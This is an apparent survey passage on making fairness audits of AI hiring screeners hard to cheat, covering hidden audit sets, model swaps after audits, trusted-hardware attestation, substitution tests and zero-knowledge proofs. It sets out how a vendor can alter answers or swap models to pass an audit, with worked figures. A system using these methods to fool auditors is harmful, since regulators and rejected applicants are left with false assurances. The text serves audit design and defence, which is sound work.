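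The formula also assumes that the auditor knows exactly what an honest system would answer. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting these answers from crowdworkers or from the vendor's public service. The public service is the better source for a CV screener. Crowdworkers can say who ought to pass but not whom the screener does pass, so if the auditor relied on their answers, the screener's ordinary mistakes would look like manipulation. If the system is a language model, even the public service is an imperfect source, because the model's answers can vary from run to run.

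### Hiding the questions

A company that knows what an auditor will look at can also clean up those items and neglect the rest. Reuters reported an example in December 2025 (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Meta's Ad Library is a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scam ads. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find such ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to a memo, they found fewer than 100 in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. The stated aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

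Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions were real, so the regulators' search results were accurate. But the results were no longer a fair sample of Meta's ads, because staff had cleaned up the ads that would appear in them more thoroughly than the others. A bias test with predictable questions has the same weakness, though this episode did not involve demographic bias.

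Godinot and colleagues cite the episode as a reason to hide an auditor's questions, and they propose a protocol that does so:

1. The auditor and the vendor agree on a large candidate set, such as 20,000 past applications. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions to make it more representative.
2. The vendor runs every candidate through its system and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the answers without revealing them, so that the auditor can detect any later change.
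3. The auditor draws the audit set at random from the candidates and fetches the answers for that set through private information retrieval, a way of looking up an entry in a database without revealing which entry it is.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from those answers and compares it with the limit.

Private information retrieval works by encrypting the request. The auditor makes a list with a 1 in the position of the answer it wants and a 0 in every other position, encrypts each entry, and sends the list to the vendor. The vendor can't read the list, but this kind of encryption still lets the vendor multiply each entry by the stored answer in the same position and add up the products. All the products but one are zero, so the total is the answer the auditor wanted. The total is still encrypted, and only the auditor can decrypt it.

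The vendor can still falsify answers across the whole candidate set, but it can't aim at the ones that count. It also has to overcorrect, because a random audit set may happen to show a larger gap than the candidates as a whole. Godinot and colleagues prove that a vendor can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by altering

(true gap − limit + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. Suppose the auditor of the CV screener draws 10,000 applications from 20,000, with both groups equally represented. For a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives 919 altered answers, compared with 250 in an ordinary audit. That is 4.6% of all answers instead of 2.5%, and it would raise the chance of detection with 20 check queries from 40% to 61%.

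These figures overstate the protection the protocol gives, because the theorem gives a sufficient number of alterations rather than the smallest sufficient number. A direct calculation of the sampling error suggests that altering about 620 answers, or 3.1% of them, would be enough in this example, with about a 47% chance of detection. Hiding the audit set therefore more than doubles the number of answers a vendor must alter, but it makes detection only a little more likely. Detection depends on the share of answers altered, and a larger candidate set doesn't by itself increase that share.

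Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models they had trained on three public datasets, covering credit-card defaults, criminal reoffending (the COMPAS data) and hate speech. They assumed a vendor that wanted to hide half its gap, and an auditor with up to 50 check queries and q = 0.8. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit set.

| Dataset and groups | True gap | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden audit set | Detection with 50 check queries, ordinary | Detection with 50 check queries, hidden |
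|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit-card default, gender | 0.028 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.008 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The percentages are calculated from the detection formula, not measured by trying to cheat a live audit. They also depend on how much of the gap the vendor removes. The figures for the hidden audit set are for removing the whole gap and those for the ordinary audit are for removing half, which is why the share of altered answers doubles. A real vendor might risk a smaller correction. The last row shows how weak both methods are when the gap is small and one group makes up only 8% of the cases.

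The cryptography itself takes little computing or bandwidth. A database of 128 kibibytes can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and Godinot and colleagues measured 1.1 milliseconds and about 8 kibibytes of traffic for each retrieval from a database that size. Fetching 10,000 answers one at a time would take about 11 seconds and just over 80 megabytes of traffic, not counting the preparation beforehand. Running the model on every candidate is likely to take the vendor more computing than the cryptography, especially if the model is large. An auditor could avoid a shared candidate set by having the vendor run its model on encrypted cases, but that takes far more computing and often requires changes to the model.

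A pass under this protocol applies only to the candidates used in the test, so it means little if they don't resemble real applicants. The protocol also doesn't prove that the answers came from the model customers use. Proving that would require a commitment to the model itself or attestation, which is a signed statement from hardware about what it ran.

### Changes after the audit

A vendor that answers every question honestly can still replace its model the next day. The auditor can guard against this by sending the same test cases again later. A new model then has to give the same answers on those cases, but it can behave differently on all the others. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing test cases limits later changes better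 than random sampling. This holds even if the auditor chooses each case based on earlier answers.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room for change remains. They consider a single audit of B cases from a fixed dataset, and a company that can later give any answers it likes on the rest. Even if the auditor chooses the cases as well as possible, the company can widen the gap by at least

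(N − B) / s_max

or by zero if that is negative. Here s_max is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose answers could change in a way that widens the gap. These are the rejected people in the favoured group, who could become passes, and the passed people in the other group, who could become rejections.

For the CV screener, N is 2,500 + 2,000 = 4,500 and each group has 5,000 people. If the auditor holds 1,000 cases, the gap can still rise by (4,500 − 1,000)/5,000 = 0.70, from 0.10 to 0.80. The bound reaches zero only when the auditor holds all 4,500 answers that matter.

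Even 0.70 assumes an unusual audit set, made up entirely of rejected people from the first group and passed people from the second. The pass rates in that set would be 0% and 100%, so the auditor couldn't use it to measure the gap. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 450 of the 4,500, which leaves room for a rise of about 0.81. Verma and colleagues derive a second bound for audit sets that must also give an accurate estimate of the current gap. With equal numbers from both groups and a tolerance of 0.02, the room for a rise is at least 0.79.

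These bounds describe what the old answers rule out, not what a vendor is likely to do. A screener that passed 80 percentage points more of one group than the other would stand out in any employer's records and probably be useless for hiring. The bounds also depend heavily on assuming an unlimited company, one that can use any model. Verma and colleagues tested this assumption by searching for the most biased logistic regression (a simple statistical model) or small neural network that still gave the audited answers. The changes they found were always smaller than the bound. With logistic regression on the COMPAS data, very little room for change remained once the auditor held more than about 50 cases, although the bound for an unlimited company had barely fallen.

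That result is reassuring only if the vendor has to use a simple model. In their 2024 experiments, Godinot and colleagues found that more flexible models left more room for later changes, and commercial systems are often much more flexible than a logistic regression. A vendor may also be able to override individual answers without retraining the model, according to the 2026 paper on hidden audit sets. An outsider who doesn't know what kind of system the vendor runs can't rule out changes well beyond those in the experiments.

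Repeating the audit with new cases is a more direct remedy, because the vendor can't preserve answers to questions it hasn't seen. Facchini recommends that organisations using a provider's language model stay on a fixed version where they can, record which model answered each request, and run a new audit whenever the provider retires or redirects a model or the model's identifying fingerprint changes. These steps catch ordinary updates, which can change a system's bias even when the provider doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Audits at unpredictable times are still useful, because a provider that wanted to hide a change would not announce it.

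Repeated audits cost more, and researchers have been trying to reduce that cost. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), Ajarra and Basu calculate how many labelled cases an auditor needs to check demographic parity while the owner keeps updating the model, and which updates leave parity unchanged. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues select informative questions so that each audit needs fewer, which makes it more affordable to repeat the audit after an update. The available software is less developed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that the free toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn give only a snapshot of a model's fairness, whereas Amazon's commercial SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures on successive batches of live data and can raise an alert.

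### What the auditor knows and the vendor doesn't

An auditor can also compare a vendor's answers with known correct ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who has a private set of cases and the correct answer to each. If the vendor's answers look fair but are wrong more often than a good model's would be, the auditor suspects manipulation.

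The test cases have to be private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a vendor that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and plausible, so a public dataset gives no protection. A private dataset doesn't help either if its correct answers are perfectly fair, because answers that match them closely will also look fair.

Privacy alone is often not enough either. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits of models that predicted employment from US census records or recognised features in photographs of celebrities. Depending on the task, a dishonest vendor could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the number of cases from 100 to 5,000 eliminated the hidden difference only in the easiest task, which was to recognise whether someone was smiling. In the harder tasks, honest models made many mistakes, so altered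 answers could pass for ordinary errors.

For 2,500 of the 10,000 applicants, or 25%, the CV screener's decisions disagree with the records of who would do well. Altering 250 answers would change that figure by at most 2.5 percentage points, and an auditor wouldn't notice without knowing the error rate to that precision before the alterations. Goyal and colleagues also examined whether deeper access to a model would expose such alterations.

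An auditor who can't observe a system's true behavior can compare two views of it. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers a vendor gives through its audit interface with those ordinary users receive. It proves that an auditor who sees only the audit interface can't detect any manipulation that brings the results within the fairness limit. A later revision cites the 2024 European elections, when researchers found that data from TikTok's official interface didn't match its public site. The mismatch doesn't prove that TikTok meant to deceive anyone, but nobody could have found it from the official interface alone.

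The auditor's view of a system rarely matches the customer's perfectly, even if the vendor is honest. For example, an audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for gender, while the employer's version receives only the text of a CV. The auditor could guess gender from first names, a method that was right 94.2% of the time on French names. An honest vendor would then produce mismatches in about 5.8% of cases, and the auditor would suspect manipulation only if there were significantly more.

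Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted high incomes for women at 0.24 times the rate for men. They altered about a third of its negative answers for women, which was just enough to appear to meet the four-fifths rule. The auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation with 127 cross-checks in a total budget of 750 queries. Smaller alterations are much harder to find. If the CV screener's vendor altered 2.5% of its answers, their formula gives a mismatch rate of 8.0% instead of 5.8%, and the auditor would need nearly 800 cross-checks for an 80% chance of noticing.

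The expected rate of honest mismatches has to come from an independent source, such as a census. If the vendor supplied the rate, it could overstate it, and the auditor would then mistake the altered answers for noise. The method also fails if the vendor can recognise the auditor's ordinary user account and treat it differently.

Employers are well placed to provide private cases and an ordinary user's view, because their applications are the vendor's normal traffic. But a single employer may have too few applicants for a precise test, and may not be allowed to share their CVs. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for many auditors to pool their results without sharing the cases. For each of two groups, an auditor sends the others only the number of people it tested and the number who received a positive decision. Adding up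 these counts gives the same gap between the groups as one audit of all the cases together.

Pooling creates a new way to cheat, since an auditor with ties to the vendor can invent its counts. In a test with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make a gap of 0.23 look acceptable. To counter this, Biswas and colleagues split the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries and give less weight to any auditor whose reports are inconsistent between rounds. An honest auditor's results stay fairly steady because it keeps sampling from the same cases, whereas a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its numbers to cancel out everyone else's.

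In experiments with two language models, no moderately or very unfair model passed the audit, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. However, this result depends on the assumptions that the dishonest auditors did not coordinate and that the vendor couldn't tell the audit queries from normal traffic. Models close to the limit were the hardest to judge, because a small error in the pooled estimate could reverse the verdict.

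## Showing that the tested system is the one in use

Customers don't always get the AI model they pay for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 services from three unofficial resellers of well-known language models. In 11 of them, the answers matched a different model more closely than the advertised one. Two of the resellers sold a model as GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model that anyone can download. Their customers could not have relied on a bias test of GPT-5, however good the test was. Because all three resellers were unofficial, these results are weak evidence about established vendors.

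Comparing model files would be an easy way to check that the tested system is the one in use, but the vendor won't give outsiders its model. Even if it shows a file to an auditor, that file may not be the one that answers requests.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor can therefore keep a model's hash instead of the model and use it later to check whether another file is identical.

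A vendor can commit to a model without revealing it by publishing the model's hash. If the vendor later shows a court or an auditor a different file, that file's hash won't match the published one. A bare hash doesn't protect a secret that has few possible values. If the vendor published the hash of a decision threshold, for example, a competitor could try 0.01, 0.02 and so on until one matched. To prevent this, the vendor appends a long random number to the threshold before hashing it, and later reveals both so that the hash can be checked.

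A commitment still doesn't show which model answered a request. The vendor could commit to a fair model and run another one.

### Trusted hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can close this gap. It is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read or change the contents. When a TEE starts, the processor hashes the software inside it and can then sign the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

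In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) says the recipient of an attestation has to check that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the hash matches software the recipient trusts, and that the attestation contains a random number the recipient has just sent. The random number stops a vendor from reusing an attestation from a time when it ran the right software.

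The processor hashes only the software present at the start, but a model is often downloaded separately later, so that software has to check the model. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the attested software contains the expected hashes of the model's files and loads only files that match. Anyone who has verified the software then knows which model it can run.

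### What counts as the same system

Two systems with identical weights can make different decisions. Suppose the CV screener scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and passes those who reach a threshold. The vendor tested it at 0.60, where it passes 50% of one group and 40% of the other. An employer with few vacancies then raises the threshold to 0.80.

| Threshold | First group passed | Second group passed | Gap | Impact ratio |
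|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 75% | 72% | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The weights have the same hash in every row. Raising the threshold halves the gap but also lowers the impact ratio from exactly four-fifths to well below it.

Changing the cut-off score can even reverse the direction of a disparity. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) applied different cut-offs to one set of ratings from a language model. White applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants with a cut-off of 4 and less often with a cut-off of 5, although the sample was too small to measure the difference at 5 precisely.

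The system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before each CV, can matter as much. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to discriminate, and the models showed little bias in a simple hiring task. They then added realistic details that an employer might consider routine, such as a company's name and culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Other changes to a prompt have smaller effects. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), asking models to explain their hiring judgements raised the average disparity only from 0.065 to 0.072 in one setting and from 0.063 to 0.072 in another.

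Filters are also part of the system. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that a privacy step, which replaced applicants' names with a placeholder, was incompatible with the safety filter of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Changing the privacy step or the filter could alter decisions even if the model's weights stay the same. So could changing the retrieval data, which are documents the system looks up as it works, such as profiles of successful employees.

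For a claim about bias, "the same system" has to mean the same weights, prompts, filters, retrieval data, decision threshold, and reasoning and sampling settings. The vendor can list the hash of each component in one file, called a manifest, and have the TEE attest to the manifest. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes a similar attestation, with a signed log of every change to the rules that shape a model's output. Bicakci's design for AI systems that score grant applications also hashes each application as it arrived and as the model received it, so an applicant could check that nobody had removed part of it in between.

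*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that when a vendor screens applicants for many employers, each position needs its own analysis of adverse impact. Each position may also have its own prompt and threshold, so one manifest rarely covers a whole product.

### From an audit to an individual answer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to link a test result to every answer a user receives, without the vendor having to reveal its model to anyone or the auditor having to show the vendor the test questions.

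1. **Preparing the model.** A TEE starts from published software, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The vendor checks the attestation, encrypts its model so that only this TEE can read it, and uploads it. If the model is too large for the audit, the TEE makes a quantised version, which stores each number less precisely and takes up less memory. It then publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the two versions.
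2. **Running the audit.** The vendor sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test code and data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed area that keeps the model and the test code from interfering with anything else.
3. **Publishing the result.** The TEE releases a single overall result, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the code and the data. Both go into a transparency log, a public record in which anyone can detect later alterations.
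4. **Answering users.** Another TEE downloads the attestations from the log. The vendor loads its model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. The user verifies the TEE, sends an encrypted prompt, and gets back an answer with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

With a CV screener, the user is the employer. A rejected applicant would need the employer to pass on the attestation, but could then show which model screened the application and how that model performed in the audit.

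The design is weak at its first step, because a vendor may test the quantised version and serve the full one. The attestation proves that the quantised version was made from the full one, but the two may not be equally biased. In the prototype, a quantised model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the unquantised model, although the two also had different limits on text length. If a system's gap is close to the maximum allowed, the auditor should test the exact version in use.

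For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering summarization, general knowledge and toxic language. None measured demographic bias, but the same method could run a bias test such as BBQ.

They put the cost of running the model in the enclave at 21.7 times the cost on a GPU, but their own prices imply that it was about 48 times. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $0.12 on a GPU and $5.80 in the enclave. The figure of 21.7 comes from the price on an ordinary processor, which was $2.61. At the speeds they measured, processing a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

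### What GPUs changed

Most of that overhead came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in TEE support could reduce the multiple to about five, but noted that this support did not yet extend to several GPUs at once. By June 2026 it did, and in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran large models on up to eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs with encrypted links between them. Well-configured systems lost 1–3% of their speed when answering requests, while standard software lost 30–40%.

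Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, and other researchers have measured higher costs on Nvidia's older H100. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a loss of 4–8%. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that one model lost 15% of its speed and another 17%. (They report 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the lower speed.)

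Those figures leave out the time needed to attest to a test. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) measured it on an H100, also with Llama-3.1-8B. Its attestation ties a test score to the hashes of the model and the test data. This made a general-knowledge test take between 2.5% and 11% longer, on top of the overhead of running in a TEE. The percentage is much higher for very short jobs, because hashing the model takes about 27 seconds regardless of the job's length. A service can avoid most of this delay by hashing the model once, when it starts.

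With overheads this low, a vendor that already uses recent Nvidia GPUs can no longer plausibly say that attestation would be too slow or expensive. It may still object to the engineering work, or to losing the freedom to change its system unnoticed.

### Tests without the vendor's help

If a vendor doesn't offer attestation, outsiders can compare its answers with those of the promised model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) is a recent test that needs only the returned text and a copy of the promised model. For each response, the tester uses the copy to calculate

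z = (how improbable the response is − how improbable a typical response would be) ÷ standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, which can shift all the scores together. The tester corrects for this by adjusting the copy's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until the scores average about zero. The tester then counts the responses with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

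With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. The developers also simulated providers that secretly sent a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. In 13 of 16 cases, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. In one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model in the same size, the test never detected it, even with 400 requests. A switch between versions of one model, as happens in an ordinary update, can therefore be among the hardest changes to detect.

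Honest changes to a model's settings can also look like fraud. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that write software. Some permitted changes, such as switching off reasoning, altered a model's behaviour more than small edits to its weights did. Three earlier tests wrongly flagged every honest service that had switched reasoning off as dishonest. CertClaim flags a service only if no single configuration from a list of permitted ones explains all the evidence. Across 18 experimental settings, it rated a dishonest service as more suspicious than an honest one 99.2% of the time on average.

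A bias auditor also needs to test each permitted configuration for bias. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning can reduce bias, so a provider could turn it off, pass CertClaim because that setting is permitted, and serve a more biased system than the one the auditor tested. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with accuracy. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service.

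Zhang and colleagues also tried two tests on services whose true models they knew. One test missed 5% of model substitutions and the other missed about 19%. The researchers warn that passing a test applies only to the period when the measurements were taken.

Such tests suit well-known language models better than a proprietary CV screener. Outsiders have no trusted copy of the screener for comparison, and a pass or a rejection contains far less information than a paragraph of text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates several kinds of substitution test and discusses trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a possible route to proof. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the provider publishes a commitment to its model and another to the calculations behind each answer, and auditors check randomly chosen requests. Cryptographic proofs could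 show that every answer came from the committed model without relying on trusted hardware, but for large models they still take far more computing.

### Poor tests, broken hardware and frequent updates

Attestation proves which test ran, but it doesn't show that the test was good. A vendor could get a valid attestation for a test of only 50 applicants. *AI Identity* (2026) notes more generally that a TEE faithfully runs whatever code it receives.

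Attestation mainly reduces the risk of substitution. If it cut a biased vendor's chance of passing with a substitute model from 5% to 0.1%, a pass could multiply the odds that the vendor's claim is true by up to 1,000, rather than up to 20. But attestation doesn't stop a vendor from running ten small tests and publishing only the best. The transparency log could also serve as a register of tests if it recorded the start of every audit and the hash of the test plan.

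The attestation also covers only what happens inside the TEE. If the screener returns a score and the employer applies the threshold in a spreadsheet, the attestation can't show who passed.

Everyone involved must trust the company that makes the hardware, since it could sign false attestations. In the prototype this was Amazon, which also ran the data centre. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to defeat TEEs' protections, and some of these attacks require physical access to the machine. An attestation identifies the firmware and software in use, so users can reject versions with known flaws, but not versions whose flaws nobody has reported.

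Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that users can choose which attestation to trust. This makes it harder to forge every attestation, but it also gives an attacker more chances to steal the model or the test data. For example, if an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of two types of TEE, the chance of forging both attestations is 0.05² = 0.25%, while the chance of stealing the model or the test data from at least one TEE is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. *AI Identity* describes a protocol that lets TEEs from Intel and AMD verify each other. However, all the GPU measurements described above come from Nvidia hardware, so everyone would still have to trust Nvidia even with a mix of Intel and AMD processors.

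Routine updates also cause problems, because any change to the manifest produces a new hash. Even correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt leaves the system without a matching test result. A vendor that updates its screener every week and collects applications for two months before each test would never have a current result.

The amount of retesting can depend on what changed. If only the threshold changes, the auditor can recalculate the pass rates from stored scores without running the model again, and one certificate can cover a range of thresholds. A new prompt, filter or set of weights requires a new run, but the auditor can use stored applications inside a TEE and finish much sooner than with new ones. The vendor never sees those applications, but it sees the result after each update and could gradually learn which changes improve the result, so the auditor should replace the applications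 from time to time.

A vendor can also have several configurations tested in advance and switch between them freely. Three prompts, two reasoning settings and four thresholds make 24 configurations, but testing them takes only six runs of the model, because all four thresholds can be applied to the same outputs.

A public registry would list every version of the system, tested or not, with the hash of its manifest, its dates of use and any test results. A rejected applicant could look up the version in use on the day of the decision and see whether it had passed a test. Software for part of this already exists. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a tool that produces a signed inventory of a model's training, with hashes that anyone can compare with the files.

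Test results also need an expiry date, because the mix of applicants can change even if the system stays the same. The screener that passed 60% of engineering applicants and 20% of clerical applicants in both groups had an overall gap of 0.10. If 4,500 of the 5,000 people in the first group apply for engineering the next year, but only 1,500 of the 5,000 in the second, every hash will still match but the gap will rise to 0.24.

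## Zero-knowledge proofs that a secret model is fair

Relying on an attestation means trusting the company that made the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof can give a similar assurance without special hardware. The vendor runs a calculation on its secret model and produces a piece of data that anyone can use to check that the result is right, without seeing the model. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

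The prover holds the secret and the verifier checks the proof. Here, the prover is the vendor and the verifier is an auditor. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists the three properties such a proof must have. *Completeness* means that an honest vendor with a true statement can convince an honest auditor. *Soundness* means that a vendor with a false statement has only a negligible chance of convincing the auditor, however it cheats. *Zero knowledge* means that the auditor learns nothing about the secret except that the statement is true, even if the auditor breaks the rules.

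### Checking a sum without redoing it

It may seem impossible to check a calculation without seeing what went into it. A small example shows how it can work. Suppose the CV screener has decided four applications, and the vendor claims that it passed three. Label the applications (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and write their decisions as 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 is a pass. The formula

f(x, y) = 1 − y + xy

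gives the right decision for each application. It also has a value at every other point, and the check relies on these extra values. The vendor commits to f, and then:

1. The vendor adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, g(x) = 1 + x. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3, which matches the claim. The auditor then picks a random x, say 5, where g(5) = 6.
2. The vendor puts 5 in place of x and sends h(y) = 1 + 4y. The auditor checks that h(0) + h(1) = 1 + 5 = 6, and picks a random y, say 7, where h(7) = 29.
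3. The vendor proves from its commitment that f(5, 7) really is 29.

A vendor that claimed four passes would have to send a false g, such as 1 + 2x, to make g(0) + g(1) equal 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false line almost certainly has the wrong value (here 11 instead of 6). The vendor then has to prove that wrong value in the next step, and the error carries through to the last step, where it conflicts with the commitment. Real systems pick x and y from about 2^255 possible values, so a false claim is extremely unlikely to pass by luck.

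Cryptographers call this the sumcheck protocol. Doubling the number of decisions adds only one round, so a million decisions take 20 rounds. In this basic version, the vendor's messages still reveal something about the decisions, which a zero-knowledge version hides with random masks.

Most of a model's computation is multiplication and addition, which the same method can cover. Other steps, such as comparing a score with a threshold, usually need lookup tables or extra constraints. The auditor needs little computation to check a proof, but *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) points out that producing one often takes the vendor orders of magnitude more computation than the calculation itself.

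### One proof for the CV screener

An audit of the screener could go as follows.

1. **Commit.** The vendor and the auditor agree on the measure, the groups and the limit. The vendor then publishes a commitment to the model's weights and decision threshold.
2. **Receive the test data.** The auditor sends 10,000 applications, 5,000 from each group, with a group label on each.
3. **Compute inside the proof.** The vendor runs the model on every application, counts the passes in each group and compares the gap with the limit. It builds a proof that it did all of this correctly, with a model that matches the commitment.
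4. **Verify.** The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the applications and the limit.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the vendor would avoid division. Instead of comparing 0.50 − 0.40 with 0.12, it would show that

2,500 × 5,000 − 2,000 × 5,000 ≤ 0.12 × 5,000 × 5,000

The left side is 2.5 million and the right side is 3 million, so the statement is true and the vendor can prove it. If the limit were 0.05, the right side would be 1.25 million, and the vendor could not produce a valid proof for this model. The auditor learns that the gap on these applications is at most 0.12, but not that it is 0.10.

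"Fair" in the title of a zero-knowledge proof can mean three different things: that a fairness measure is within its limit on a given dataset, that a mathematical bound holds for the model itself, or that the developer trained the model under a fairness constraint.

### Fair on a given set of records

The proof about the screener is of the first kind. zkAudit, a general tool from 2024, works the same way. The owner commits to a model or dataset, then proves the result of an agreed check without revealing the model or data.

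In August 2026, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues applied the idea to American mortgage lending in *ZK-SR117*. SR 11-7 is the Federal Reserve's guidance on how banks should manage model risk. They trained a logistic regression to predict approvals from income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio, and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. They then proved the model's demographic parity gap between white and nonwhite applicants on 32,768 real applications from 2022.

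A single proof covering all the decisions failed because the running total outgrew the range of numbers the software could handle. At 8,192 records, the result was wrong by 98%. The experiment therefore used 32 proofs, each covering a batch of 1,024 records. Each proof establishes how many applicants from each group were in its batch and how many of them the model approved. Anyone can add up these counts and calculate the gap in approval rates between groups. Each proof took about four seconds to make, and checking all 32 took less than two seconds.

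The proved gap was 0.0624, compared with 0.0653 across all 102,477 applications kept out of training. A difference of that size is ordinary sampling error. Because the batch counts are public, an auditor learns more than whether the model passed or failed, but nothing about individual borrowers.

The software does not implement some parts of the design. It builds the model's weights into the proof system instead of committing to them separately. When Uddin and colleagues checked a proof made with one version of the model against another version's key, the check failed, so the auditor would notice a swap between versions. But the auditor cannot independently confirm which weights the key represents.

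Uddin and colleagues also compare their approach with trusted hardware, which they concede is faster and simpler to use today. The only advantage they claim for a proof is that it removes the need to trust the hardware's manufacturer. That is worth a few minutes of computing for a four-feature model, but large models need much more.

### Fair by a bound on the model

The second kind of statement needs no test set. It concerns what the model could do to any input of a certain sort.

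Yadav and colleagues certify *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should get the same decision. Their FairProof system gives each person a radius. If an applicant's radius is 0.8, then changing protected characteristics such as sex, and changing everything else by a total distance of up to 0.8, would leave the decision the same. Formally, a model f has radius ε at a person x* if

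f(x) = f(x*) for every x whose distance from x* is at most ε

where the distance ignores protected characteristics.

A very simple screener shows how to calculate the radius. It passes an applicant if

3 × test score + 4 × experience + 2 × (1 for a man, 0 for a woman) − 10

is zero or more. A woman with a test score of 2 and experience of 2 gets 4 points, and a man with the same record would get 6. The distance to the nearest rejected record is the points divided by √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is 0.8 for her and 1.2 for him. Her certified radius is the smaller figure, 0.8. A woman with a test score of 1 and experience of 1.5 gets −1 point and fails, but a man with her record would get +1 and pass. No radius can be certified for her, because changing her sex alone changes the decision.

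The neural networks in FairProof divide the space of possible inputs into many flat-sided regions, and within each one the network behaves like a simple formula of this kind. The algorithm starts in the applicant's region and searches outwards for the nearest surface where the decision changes. It repeats the search for every combination of protected characteristics and keeps the shortest distance. To keep the proof manageable, it measures the distance to the whole plane that contains a surface, which is never further away than the surface. The certified radius may therefore be too small, but never too large. For a model of German credit data, one certificate took 1.17 minutes on average.

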